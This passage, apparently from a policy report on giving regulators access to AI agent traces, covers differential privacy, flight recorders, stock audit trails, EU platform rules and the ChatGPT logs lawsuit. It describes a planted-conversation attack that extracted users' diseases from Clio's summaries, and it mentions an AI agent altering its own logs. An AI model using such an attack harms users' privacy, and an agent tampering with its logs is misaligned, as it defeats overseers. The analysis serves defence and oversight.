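3. If the target's conversation lands in the same group, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes the description, often with the disease in it. Otherwise the group is too small and Clio drops it.

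In the most successful test, which used Qwen models, the attack named a disease for 65 percent of the targets and was almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed Clio's instructions, the attack named a disease for only 17 percent of the targets, though it was right every time. When the researchers mixed each target with 100,000 other conversations, that share fell to 2 percent, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Clio's auditing step flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top rating for privacy.

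Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It reveals the sampling period only after a study ends, it takes a random sample of a very large number of conversations, and staff review every description. A team at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider planted conversations. (One of them, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and helped to develop Urania, a rival to Clio.)

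Random sampling is probably the best of Anthropic's defences. If a study includes 1 conversation in 100, there is a 99 percent chance that it omits the target's conversation, however many fake ones the attacker sends. But this protects people only from attacks on a single conversation in a single study. Nobody can say how much the other defences add.

Annamalai and colleagues think similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are also vulnerable in principle, but have not attacked them. OpenAI's system sorts conversations into fixed categories, so its descriptions are less likely to include private details. It publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, but an attacker could create some of those users.

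### The definition of differential privacy

With differential privacy, the company adds random noise to a result so that the result would look almost the same with or without any one record. This limits how much an attacker can learn from a record's inclusion, no matter what the attacker already knows or how many fake records they add.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results:

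Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with Ruth Okafor's record as without it. The limit rises to about 2.7 times when ε is 1 and 148 times when ε is 5. Delta (δ) is the amount by which a probability may exceed the limit set by ε. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published the entire dataset with probability δ could still satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

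### Adding noise to a count

The right amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the true result. The sensitivity of a count is 1. If a shop never refunds a customer more than £500, the sensitivity of its total refunds is £500. The Laplace method, one of the simplest, draws noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Its spread, *b*, is the sensitivity divided by ε, and its standard deviation is about 1.41 × *b*.

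Suppose 4,000 of the shop's customers received a refund over £100 last year with no recorded approval. The shop counts each customer once and chooses an ε of 0.1, so *b* is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14. The published figure has about a 95 percent chance of being between 3,970 and 4,030, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

If there were only 3 such customers, the shop might publish 17, or −9. A shop with no such customers would have a 37 percent chance of publishing 3 or more, so a reader could conclude very little from a small number.

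The method meets the definition because the probability of a given figure falls by a factor of e^(1/*b*) for each unit of distance from the true count. Removing one customer changes the true count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any given figure by a factor of at most e^0.1.

### Protecting one trace or one user

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. If each trace is a record, the guarantee covers one complaint. For a customer who complained 20 times, an ε of 0.1 per complaint adds up to 2 across all of them, and the limit rises from 1.11 times to 7.4 times.

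To protect customers properly, the shop has to treat everything from one person as a single record. It can count each customer once, as above, or limit how many complaints it counts from each. With a limit of 20 complaints, the sensitivity is 20 and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 283.

Agents' traces make this choice harder because several people can appear in one trace. Protecting each customer does little for Dan, the manager, who may appear in thousands of traces. The shop, not the customer or Dan, is the user of the company that hosts the model. Treating each business account as one record would hide the shop's conduct along with its customers' complaints. A regulator would want the protection to cover customers and employees but not the shop itself.

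### How repeated questions use up the budget

Each answer reveals a little about the data, and under the simplest rule the epsilons add up, so ten questions at ε = 0.1 give a total of 1. If a researcher could ask the same question 100 times, the average of the answers would have a standard deviation of only 1.4, which is enough to distinguish 3 from 17. But the total ε would be 10, which would allow one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000. A company therefore has to limit the total ε and refuse further questions about the same data once that limit is reached.

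Counts for separate regions cause no more privacy loss than one count if each customer belongs to only one region, and calculations on figures that are already public cause none. More refined ways of adding up the privacy loss use δ and can give a lower total for a long series of questions.

Even so, the budget is a practical problem for oversight. Publishing a weekly figure that uses 0.1 of the budget each time would use 5.2 in a year, because the same customer might complain every week and so the weekly amounts add up. If researchers use up the budget on routine studies, a regulator may have none left in an emergency, so somebody has to divide it up in advance.

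### Why the method hides what investigators look for

Suppose an investigator has a test for whether one person's record is in the data, and it raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. With an ε of 1 and no δ, the chance of an alarm when the record is present is at most e × 5 percent, or 13.6 percent. This limit applies to any test with that false alarm rate, whether an attacker is looking for Ruth Okafor's operation or an investigator is looking for her £240 refund, because both are looking for one record.

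The method is much better at revealing widespread problems than rare ones. The table shows this for a count with Laplace noise, where each customer is counted once and the false alarm rate is 5 percent.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Highest possible chance of detecting one person | Customers affected for a 95 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 5.5% | About 46 |
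| 1 | 1.4 | 13.6% | About 5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 99.4% | 1 |

At an ε of 0.1, a single unapproved refund can't be detected from the total, but a fault that affected 50 customers would usually show up, even among millions of complaints. A regulator could then use the total as grounds for requesting the traces. This works only if somebody thought to count unapproved refunds.

Anthropic faced the same conflict with Clio, which does not use differential privacy. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to catch people who break its rules, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam this way, although none of the conversations broke the rules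 by itself.

### Urania and the cost of a formal guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to give Clio a formal guarantee because it produces free text. Liu and colleagues, at Google, found a way to do it. In Urania, the model that writes the descriptions never sees a conversation or a summary of one:

1. A differentially private method finds the centres of the groups, and software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
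2. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that fall below a threshold.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
4. Software counts the keywords in each group and adds noise. One conversation can change five counts, so the noise is five times as large as it would be for one keyword.
5. Another model writes a description from the most common keywords alone.

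Hidden instructions in a conversation can affect which keywords a model picks for it, but they cannot make the last model reveal text it never received.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72 percent of the topics that the non-private version found. At the strictest, it covered 8 percent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting gave a fairly loose privacy guarantee, because the epsilons of its parts added up to about 5.

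Language models comparing the two sets of descriptions chose Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time, but this is only weak evidence that little was lost. When a user had asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private description mentioned Russian, while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When a model scored the descriptions separately, both methods averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

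Urania resisted an attack better than Clio did. Annamalai and colleagues tried their planted conversations on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, a very weak guarantee. When the attack named a disease, it was right 15 to 51 percent of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100 percent against Clio. The noise had put the wrong diseases into some descriptions. At an ε of 50, the attack was right 58 to 100 percent of the time.

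With enough data, researchers can use much stricter privacy settings. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. Their total ε was at most 0.04, and they described about 800 groups of conversations without looking at any prompts or images. The guarantee covers each conversation individually, not all of a user's conversations together. They also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations and kept only the social-media groups that matched trends they already knew about. This works well for describing common uses, but it would miss an unfamiliar kind of misuse.

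Researchers are still looking for methods that lose less information. *SHIP* (2026), for example, proposes an alternative and compares it with Urania, among others.

### The Facebook URLs dataset

Facebook tried differential privacy on a much larger scale before any of these systems existed. It worked with Social Science One, a body set up to give academics access to companies' data. In February 2020 they released more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook, including how many people had viewed, clicked on or shared each one.

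*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) describes the dataset's main protections. The dataset includes only web addresses with at least 100 public shares, and this cutoff is slightly noisy. The counts have Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and the amount depends on the type of interaction. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) notes that noise doesn't protect the web addresses themselves, because users had already shared them publicly. A web address can contain private details, so Facebook removed common patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses.

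The data were good enough for studying popular sources. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) used them to measure the popularity of news outlets and reported that the noise was low enough for reliable estimates. The data are less useful for studying fringe material, because links below the cutoff are missing and a small group that spreads poor-quality news may not show up in the totals.

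Researchers also have to account for the noise in their calculations, because treating noisy figures as exact can make a relationship between two variables look weaker than it is. The statisticians Georgina Evans and Gary King worked out corrections, mainly for simple linear models.

The most serious problem, unrelated to noise, was that the dataset left out American users whose political leaning Facebook had not estimated. According to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, these users accounted for more than half of the engagement. The error came to light in September 2021. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed it when he compared the dataset with a separate Facebook report on its most viewed content. Differential privacy limits what a total reveals about one person, but it does not ensure that the total includes everyone it should.

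### Which questions totals can answer

Totals work well for showing trends. If the number of customers with unapproved refunds rose from 4,000 to 5,000 in the year after the shop changed models, noise with a standard deviation of 14 on each figure could not explain the increase. The totals would not show whether the new model caused it.

They can also answer questions about rates, as long as the event is not too rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of American conversations on Anthropic's consumer app were about elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent of conversations broke the company's rules on election integrity. The first figure is reliable, but the second represents no more than about five conversations in the sample, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Noise at an ε of 0.1 would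 have hidden a count that small.

Comparing companies requires consistent definitions as well as enough data. If one shop counts a manager's approval by phone and another does not, their totals are not comparable, even if they contain little noise.

Labelling errors may matter more than noise. If a language model wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 of the shop's 3.65 million yearly complaints as unapproved refunds, it adds 3,650 false cases, nearly as many as the 4,000 customers with real ones. A regulator should base totals on fields that software records directly, such as a refund's amount and approver, and use a model's labels only where no such field exists.

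### Checking that the totals are honest

Someone who sees only a total cannot tell whether it was invented. The most thorough check is to run an agreed program in a secure environment, on records that match a tree head already held by an outside witness. The environment should also draw the noise. An organization that drew its own noise could redraw until it got a number it liked, and the published figure would no longer have the promised privacy guarantee.

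An easier check is to compare the totals with someone else's, as Giglietto did. If the shop reports 90,000 refunds and the payment service lists 100,000, noise with a standard deviation of 14 cannot explain the gap. This check depends on knowing how much noise companies add, which is a good reason to require them to publish it.

A regulator could also plant records, much as the attackers did with Clio. Suppose 500 testers buy furniture and complain about it, and each mentions that the delivery driver wore a green hat. After the year ends, the regulator asks how many customers mentioned a green hat. At an ε of 0.1, an honest shop that labelled the complaints correctly would answer within about 30 of the true number 95 percent of the time. A figure of 300 would suggest that many complaints were not counted. The test works only if the shop cannot recognise the testers or learn about the hat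 in advance. It cannot show whether the shop records approvals truthfully. To check that, someone would have to look at individual refunds and ask the managers who supposedly approved them.

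## How other fields disclose standardised records

Regulators in other fields have spent decades getting companies to hand over standardised records, and their experience gives some idea of what such schemes cost and how they fail. Airliners carry recorders for accident investigators, and American stockbrokers report their orders to a shared database. Large online platforms in the EU must explain their moderation decisions and give researchers access to some of their data. A copyright lawsuit over ChatGPT has also given outsiders access to AI records on a large scale.

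| Scheme | Who sets the format | Who holds the records | Who may read them, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Aviation regulators | The airline, until an accident | Official investigators, to find the cause |
| Pooled data from routine flights (ASIAS) | US airlines and their regulator | A nonprofit contractor | Analysts, for approved safety studies |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The SEC and the exchanges | A central processor | Market regulators, to police trading |
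| EU Transparency Database | European Commission | European Commission | Anyone, for any purpose |
| EU researcher access (Article 40) | No set format | The platform | Approved researchers, to study risks to society |
| ChatGPT logs | OpenAI | OpenAI, which gave the other side a sample | The publishers' lawyers and experts, for the lawsuit |

### Flight recorders and pooled flight data

US rules require the flight data recorder of any airliner built since August 2002 to store 88 measurements. The rules set a range, accuracy and recording interval for each one. The compass heading, for example, must be accurate to within two degrees and recorded every second, while vertical acceleration must be recorded eight times a second. An investigator can therefore plot the last minutes of a flight even if she has never dealt with the airline. OpenTelemetry, by comparison, requires only two attributes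 for a model call.

After an aircraft accident in the United States, the flight recorders go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the aviation regulator. The NTSB looks for causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone, and courts cannot admit its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. The airline and the manufacturer send engineers to help, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but their lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The NTSB relies on the companies' expertise, much as the Hugging Face investigators relied on OpenAI's, but it decides what to examine and what to publish.

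A second recorder stores cockpit sound, and the rules on disclosing it are much stricter. Federal law forbids the NTSB from releasing the audio, though the agency may publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

Even these recorders have gaps. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop overwrote the event. Congress responded that May by requiring voice recorders that hold 25 hours. When a Jeju Air jet crashed in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people, both of its recorders stopped about four minutes before the impact.

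Accidents are also too rare to reveal most dangers in time. Many airlines therefore analyse data from routine flights for events such as an approach that was too fast. Since 2007, US airlines have pooled such data, together with crews' reports of their own mistakes, in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, and the nonprofit MITRE runs it.

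Airlines share flight data voluntarily, partly because the data are hard to use against them. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using routine flight data to punish an airline or its crews, except for crimes and deliberate acts. A board of government and industry members approves each study of the data. An airline can compare itself with the average but not with a named competitor. The public generally cannot obtain the data through freedom-of-information requests.

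One early study found that warnings of dangerously close terrain clustered in the hills around San Francisco Bay, a pattern that investigating accidents alone could not have revealed. The FAA then adjusted the altitudes controllers assigned to aircraft there.

When records are shared confidentially, outsiders cannot tell what the FAA and the airlines have overlooked. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed data on earlier flights there and found that, between October 2021 and December 2024, a helicopter and a commercial plane had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the records and skilled staff to run the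 same analysis before the collision, but nobody had a duty to do it.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American stock trading once had much the same format problem that AI traces have now. An order could pass through several brokers and exchanges, each with its own records. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators who wanted to follow an order across markets had to translate the records into one format. Even then, they sometimes could not match the records because the sources shared no identifying fields.

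On 6 May 2010 share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation. The SEC proposed a single audit trail in May 2010. It adopted Rule 613, which required the audit trail, in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016. According to the exchanges, the system was not fully working until July 2024, 14 years after the proposal.

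Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 500 shares, and the broker passes the order to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange. Both brokers and the exchange report what they did with the order, including any changes or cancellations, each under its own identifier. A central processor, FINRA CAT, links these identifiers in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain" and gives the sequence one number. The result is much like a trace, except that the central processor links the reports afterwards.

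The audit trail also includes orders that never became trades. An older system, which regulators still use, covers only completed trades. Some manipulators place large orders to move the price and cancel them before anyone can accept, and records of completed trades alone would not show this. An investigator of AI agents needs records of failed attempts for the same reason.

Events from different firms can be put in order only if the firms' clocks agree. Under rules that the SEC proposed in November 2026, firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, as brokers already must under the current plan. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists the other terms: a one-second tolerance for clocks used only for manual orders, clock checks before the market opens and during the day, and synchronisation logs kept for three years.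 Two clocks within the 50-millisecond limit could differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is long enough to reverse the recorded order of two automated trades. The limit would be precise enough for most AI agents, and far more precise than the estimated times in the Hugging Face case.

#### Ten times the expected volume

The 2016 plan assumed that the system would take in about 14.6 trillion records a year. It took in 109 trillion in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. Much of the growth came from automated price quotes for options, which rose from about 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion a day in March 2025.

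The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges first approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million. After a round of savings, the 2026 budget was about $156 million. FINRA (2026), the brokers' self-regulatory body, blames many of the costs on design choices written into Rule 613 and on the need for the SEC to approve changes. FINRA owns the processor, so it has an interest here, but its complaint is plausible because a rule that fixes a database's design is harder to revise than the database itself.

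The exchanges and brokers have also fought over who should pay. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on funding, and opponents have since challenged its replacement.

#### Removing the customers' names

Rule 613 was originally going to put customers' identities in the same system as their trades. Privacy objections have since removed almost all of that information:

- In March 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers.
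- In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals.
- In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the details they had already collected.

Each customer still has a code that stays the same at every broker. A regulator with a specific reason can follow one person's trading across the whole market and, if it looks suspicious, ask a broker for the name. This is similar to the arrangement suggested earlier for the furniture shop, where an investigator asks who "Employee 4" is only when the person's identity matters. Asking a broker takes longer than looking up a name in the database, but a thief who copied the database would get no names.

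Critics want to go further. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, called the system "expensive, contentious, and perilous to privacy" (Peirce (2026), in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*). In July 2026, an official inquiry into leaked SEC case files led to new demands to remove retail investors' identifiers, according to Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*. These demands reflect a fair concern about the regulator's own security, because a regulator that collects everyone's records becomes an attractive target.

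On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the Consolidated Audit Trail directly. Brokers and exchanges would report largely the same data to the SEC or its contractor, and Congress would fund the system. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) puts the intended savings at more than $100 million a year. Nasdaq, Citadel, FINRA and several other large firms and industry bodies had supported public funding. Comments are open until 25 January 2027. Because the SEC intends to keep the trading records, the debate is now mostly about who runs the system and what personal data it holds.

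They have been useful enough for FINRA to retire its own older audit trail in 2021, and no other source shows regulators individual orders across all markets. But only the SEC and the exchanges' regulatory staff may read them, so academics cannot check whether the regulators are using them well. (Brokers also have to preserve their own records under Rule 17a-4, which gives an investigator something to compare.)

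### What the EU requires of online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), anyone can read short standard entries about platforms' moderation decisions. Approved researchers can also request almost any internal data that bear on risks to society, but the application is long.

#### The Transparency Database

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. Since September 2023 the largest platforms have also had to send a copy, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission, and most others joined in February 2024. Each entry has fields for the kind of restriction, the rule the user broke, and whether software detected the problem or made the decision.

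The common format let researchers compare platforms within weeks of the launch. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), analysed 156 million entries from the first two months and found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. The entries cannot show whether TikTok was stricter, its users broke more rules, or the two companies counted decisions differently. X also reported using no automated methods, which would be surprising for a platform of its size.

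Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, of Italy's National Research Council, examined 353 million entries from eight social media platforms over the database's first 100 days. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's was the most inconsistent. They also thought the database's structure was partly unsuited to what the platforms needed to report.

Vague categories are also a problem. One of the most common reasons given in the early data was that content fell outside the "scope" of the platform's service, which could mean almost anything. *Automated Transparency* (2024), by Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues, found that platforms overwhelmingly cited their own terms and rarely the law. A platform can remove an illegal post under its terms without deciding whether it was illegal, so the database is a poor guide to how much illegal content there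 is. In July 2025, the Commission revised the categories to match those platforms use in their other reports.

An entry doesn't include the post it describes. This protects the user, but readers can't check whether the platform labelled the post correctly. A public register of refunds made by AI agents would have the same problem, because readers couldn't tell whether an entry such as "approved by staff: yes" was true.

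#### Article 40 and researchers

Article 40 of the DSA goes further, but only for very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It has separate rules for public and non-public data. Researchers who meet certain conditions can collect data that are already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts. For anything else they need approval as "vetted researchers", and must show that:

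- they belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests;
- they have disclosed who funds the work;
- they can keep the data secure;
- they need these particular data to study risks to society in the EU, or how platforms deal with them;
- they will publish the results free of charge.

A national regulator decides whether to grant access to the data. This is usually Ireland's regulator, because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. If the regulator agrees, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would create serious risks to security or trade secrets. A platform that objects must suggest an alternative, and the regulator makes the final decision. Earlier schemes such as the Facebook URLs dataset depended on the company's consent.

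The route to non-public data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules (a delegated act) took effect. The rules require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for. The regulator chooses how the researcher gets access, which can be through a secure environment if the data are sensitive. There is no common format, so a researcher comparing two platforms may have to reconcile their data herself.

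Researchers' access to public data began earlier, and the Commission has had to enforce it. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. One was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that forbade them to collect public data independently. This was the first fine under the DSA, which had applied to these companies since August 2023.

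Chatbots fit awkwardly into this scheme. The risks of a chatbot built into a designated platform count as part of that platform's risks, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed its chatbot, Grok. A separate chatbot comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. The scope of any designation also matters, because one limited to search would not obviously cover the conversations in which people ask for medical advice or help with a contract. The furniture shop's agent would have far too few users to be designated.

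### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, in litigation that combines 16 lawsuits, according to The National Law Review (2026). They wanted OpenAI's conversation records to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. There was no agreed procedure for sharing these records, so the two sides and the court had to settle the sample, format and privacy rules through legal argument.

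The publishers asked for the relevant logs in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) later told the court that it compresses old conversations for storage, after which it can search only a few facts about each, such as the date. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of *The New York Times*, so the parties agreed to use a sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked the court for 120 million, but accepted the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. That August they chose the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began retrieving them and removing identifying details.

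In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" logs it would otherwise delete, according to MediaPost's *Publishers ask judge to sanction OpenAI*. OpenAI therefore had to keep even conversations that users had deleted themselves, although those users had no part in the lawsuit, which was about newspaper articles. A later order, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), records OpenAI's objection that the few conversations it had destroyed could hardly matter because it was already keeping tens of billions. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025.

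#### Search terms or the whole sample

The main dispute was over how much of the sample the publishers would see. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms, and argued that handing over the rest would expose people who had asked about their immigration status or finances, or had wanted help writing to a partner.

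On 10 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She cited a case in which music publishers had obtained a sample of 5 million records from Anthropic. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered its whole sample voluntarily, so the court in that case had never weighed the users' privacy. OpenAI also noted that other plaintiffs in the litigation had since demanded to inspect the same conversations.

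District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could use the logs. He also distinguished ChatGPT's users, who had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI, from people whose phones the government had tapped.

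OpenAI was right that most of the conversations were irrelevant and that removing names would not make them anonymous. But a search could have missed much of the evidence, as OpenAI's first selection did in the Hugging Face case, because a reply can copy three paragraphs of an article without naming the newspaper. The other conversations also help show how people mostly use ChatGPT, which bears on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. A better compromise might have been to run the publishers' searches in a secure environment, then let their experts read a random sample of what the searches missed. The sample would have shown whether the search terms worked while exposing thousands of conversations instead of millions.

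#### The dispute over the sample's quality

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the evidence. The main allegations in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), as listed in its table of contents, are that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those the publishers had chosen, and redacted the sample until it was "unusable". According to the publishers, quoted in MediaPost, OpenAI made the replacements because it had apparently deleted the originals.

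The publishers agreed to a sample because a fair one lets them estimate how often ChatGPT copies their work. But if people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall were more likely to delete the conversation afterwards, replacing deleted conversations with surviving ones would make copying look rarer than it was. With only 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations expected, a small number of such losses would be enough to distort the estimate.

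The publishers also allege that OpenAI already had the data they requested. In a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, Сизов (2026) writes that a privacy engineer at OpenAI testified in April about a database of roughly 78 million de-identified conversations that the company had built before the lawsuit began. If that is accurate, OpenAI spent months negotiating over how to prepare 20 million conversations when it had nearly four times as many ready for its own use.

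These are one side's claims in a dispute that Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Noveck (2026) describe as an escalating fight in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says it complied with the order and accuses the Times of invading the privacy of OpenAI's users. It also lists rulings from August 2026 that dismissed some of the publishers' claims. By 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial.

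The court obtained records from an unwilling company, which few researchers could have done. But it took more than a year and a half from the first request, and the publishers say the records they received were badly flawed. A standard for retaining and de-identifying logs, agreed before any lawsuit, would have prevented much of the dispute.

### What transfers to AI traces

Some fields in an AI trace, such as times and token counts, have a standard meaning, just as a heading of 270 degrees means west on every aircraft. But most of what an investigator wants is free text about people. A trace with content capture on is therefore like a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder combined in one file. Aviation has separate disclosure rules for the two recorders, and AI regulators could set separate rules for the two kinds of trace data. Tool names, times, amounts and approvals could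 go to outside readers routinely, while the text stayed with the company until an incident justified reading it. The audit trail separates trades from names on the same principle.

Disclosing chat logs also exposes far more people than disclosing a cockpit recording. A cockpit recording usually captures a few crew members who know about the microphone and have a union to defend their interests. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations came from members of the public, most of whom didn't know that a court might order their disclosure. An investigator can't ask them all for consent, and so has to protect them by limiting how much is read.

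Volume is less of an obstacle than it looks, at least for fields without text. The furniture shop produces about 80,000 spans a day. The Consolidated Audit Trail took in an average of about 611 billion records each trading day in 2024, as many as 7.6 million such shops would produce. At that volume, its original 2025 budget is roughly $1.60 per million records, so central storage and processing for the shop's 29 million spans a year would cost about $47. That excludes the shop's own reporting costs, and spans have more varied fields than stock orders. But the calculation suggests that getting millions of small firms to report correctly would be the expensive part. The United States has only 29 stock exchanges and similar bodies to coordinate, and coordinating them still took 14 years. A regulator that needs to act quickly would do better to start with the few model providers and hosting companies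 that handle most of the traffic, though they see only part of what each agent does.

ASIAS shows that companies will share evidence of their near misses if they trust that nobody will punish them for it. Airlines have an unusual reason to share, because one airline's crash frightens every airline's passengers. AI companies gain less from a rival's safety, and the ChatGPT case gives them a reason to keep fewer records, since those records may end up in court. Protection from lawsuits might persuade more of them to share, but it could also deprive people who have been harmed of the evidence they need. One solution is to protect only the copy a company sends to the pool, so that courts can still order the company to produce the original.

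Aviation combines voluntary sharing with compulsory measures. Flight recorders were mandatory long before ASIAS existed, and the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's consent. Without similar requirements for AI, a voluntary pool of incidents would probably be limited to those that companies were willing to disclose.

Rules about the format of AI records would need revising much more often than those in aviation. An airliner may fly for 25 years without any change in what altitude means, whereas OpenTelemetry's field names for generative AI can change within months. The law should therefore specify what a record must show, such as who approved a payment, and leave the field names to a technical annex that the regulator can update without new legislation. The SEC's experience with Rule 613 is a warning against also fixing the design of the whole system in law.

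Aircraft recorders also need simpler protection than an AI agent's logs. Engineers built them to survive fire, impact and deep water, but an aircraft cannot alter its own altitude record. An AI agent might be able to alter its logs, so a rule modelled on flight recorders would have to add protection against tampering by the agent.

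## Who may demand the records, who holds them and who reads them

US accident investigators can take an airliner's flight recorders without the airline's consent, but hardly anyone has the same power over an AI agent's traces. In the refund case, the customer, Ruth Okafor, has the clearest right of any outsider to part of the trace, because British and EU data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. She could get her own messages this way, though probably not the shop's system instructions. The police or a court could obtain more, but only if there were a suspected crime or a lawsuit. The new AI laws would not help, because their rules on logs and incidents don't cover the shop's agent.

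### The EU's logging rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act has detailed rules on logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Four provisions work together:

- *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system.
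- *Article 19* requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months.
- *Article 26(6)* puts the same duty on the deployer.
- *Article 21* requires the provider to give a national authority access to the logs if the authority makes a reasoned request.

(The Act's "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market, which may not have developed the model inside it.)

The company's duties to keep logs and hand them over cover only logs it controls. If a recruitment agency runs a screening system on its own servers, the company that sold the system may have no logs to give. Article 21 does not mention deployers such as the agency. The authority would probably still get the logs, but it would have to use its power under product safety law to demand documents and data, or rely on the agency's general duty to cooperate.

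Six months is also slightly longer than some tools keep their data. The period is 181 to 184 days, so a company that relied on LangSmith's 180-day default would break the rule by one to four days. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can shorten the period.

Nobody outside government gains a right to read the logs. Under Article 86, a rejected job applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, but cannot demand the log. Researchers have no right to the logs comparable to their access to large platforms' data.

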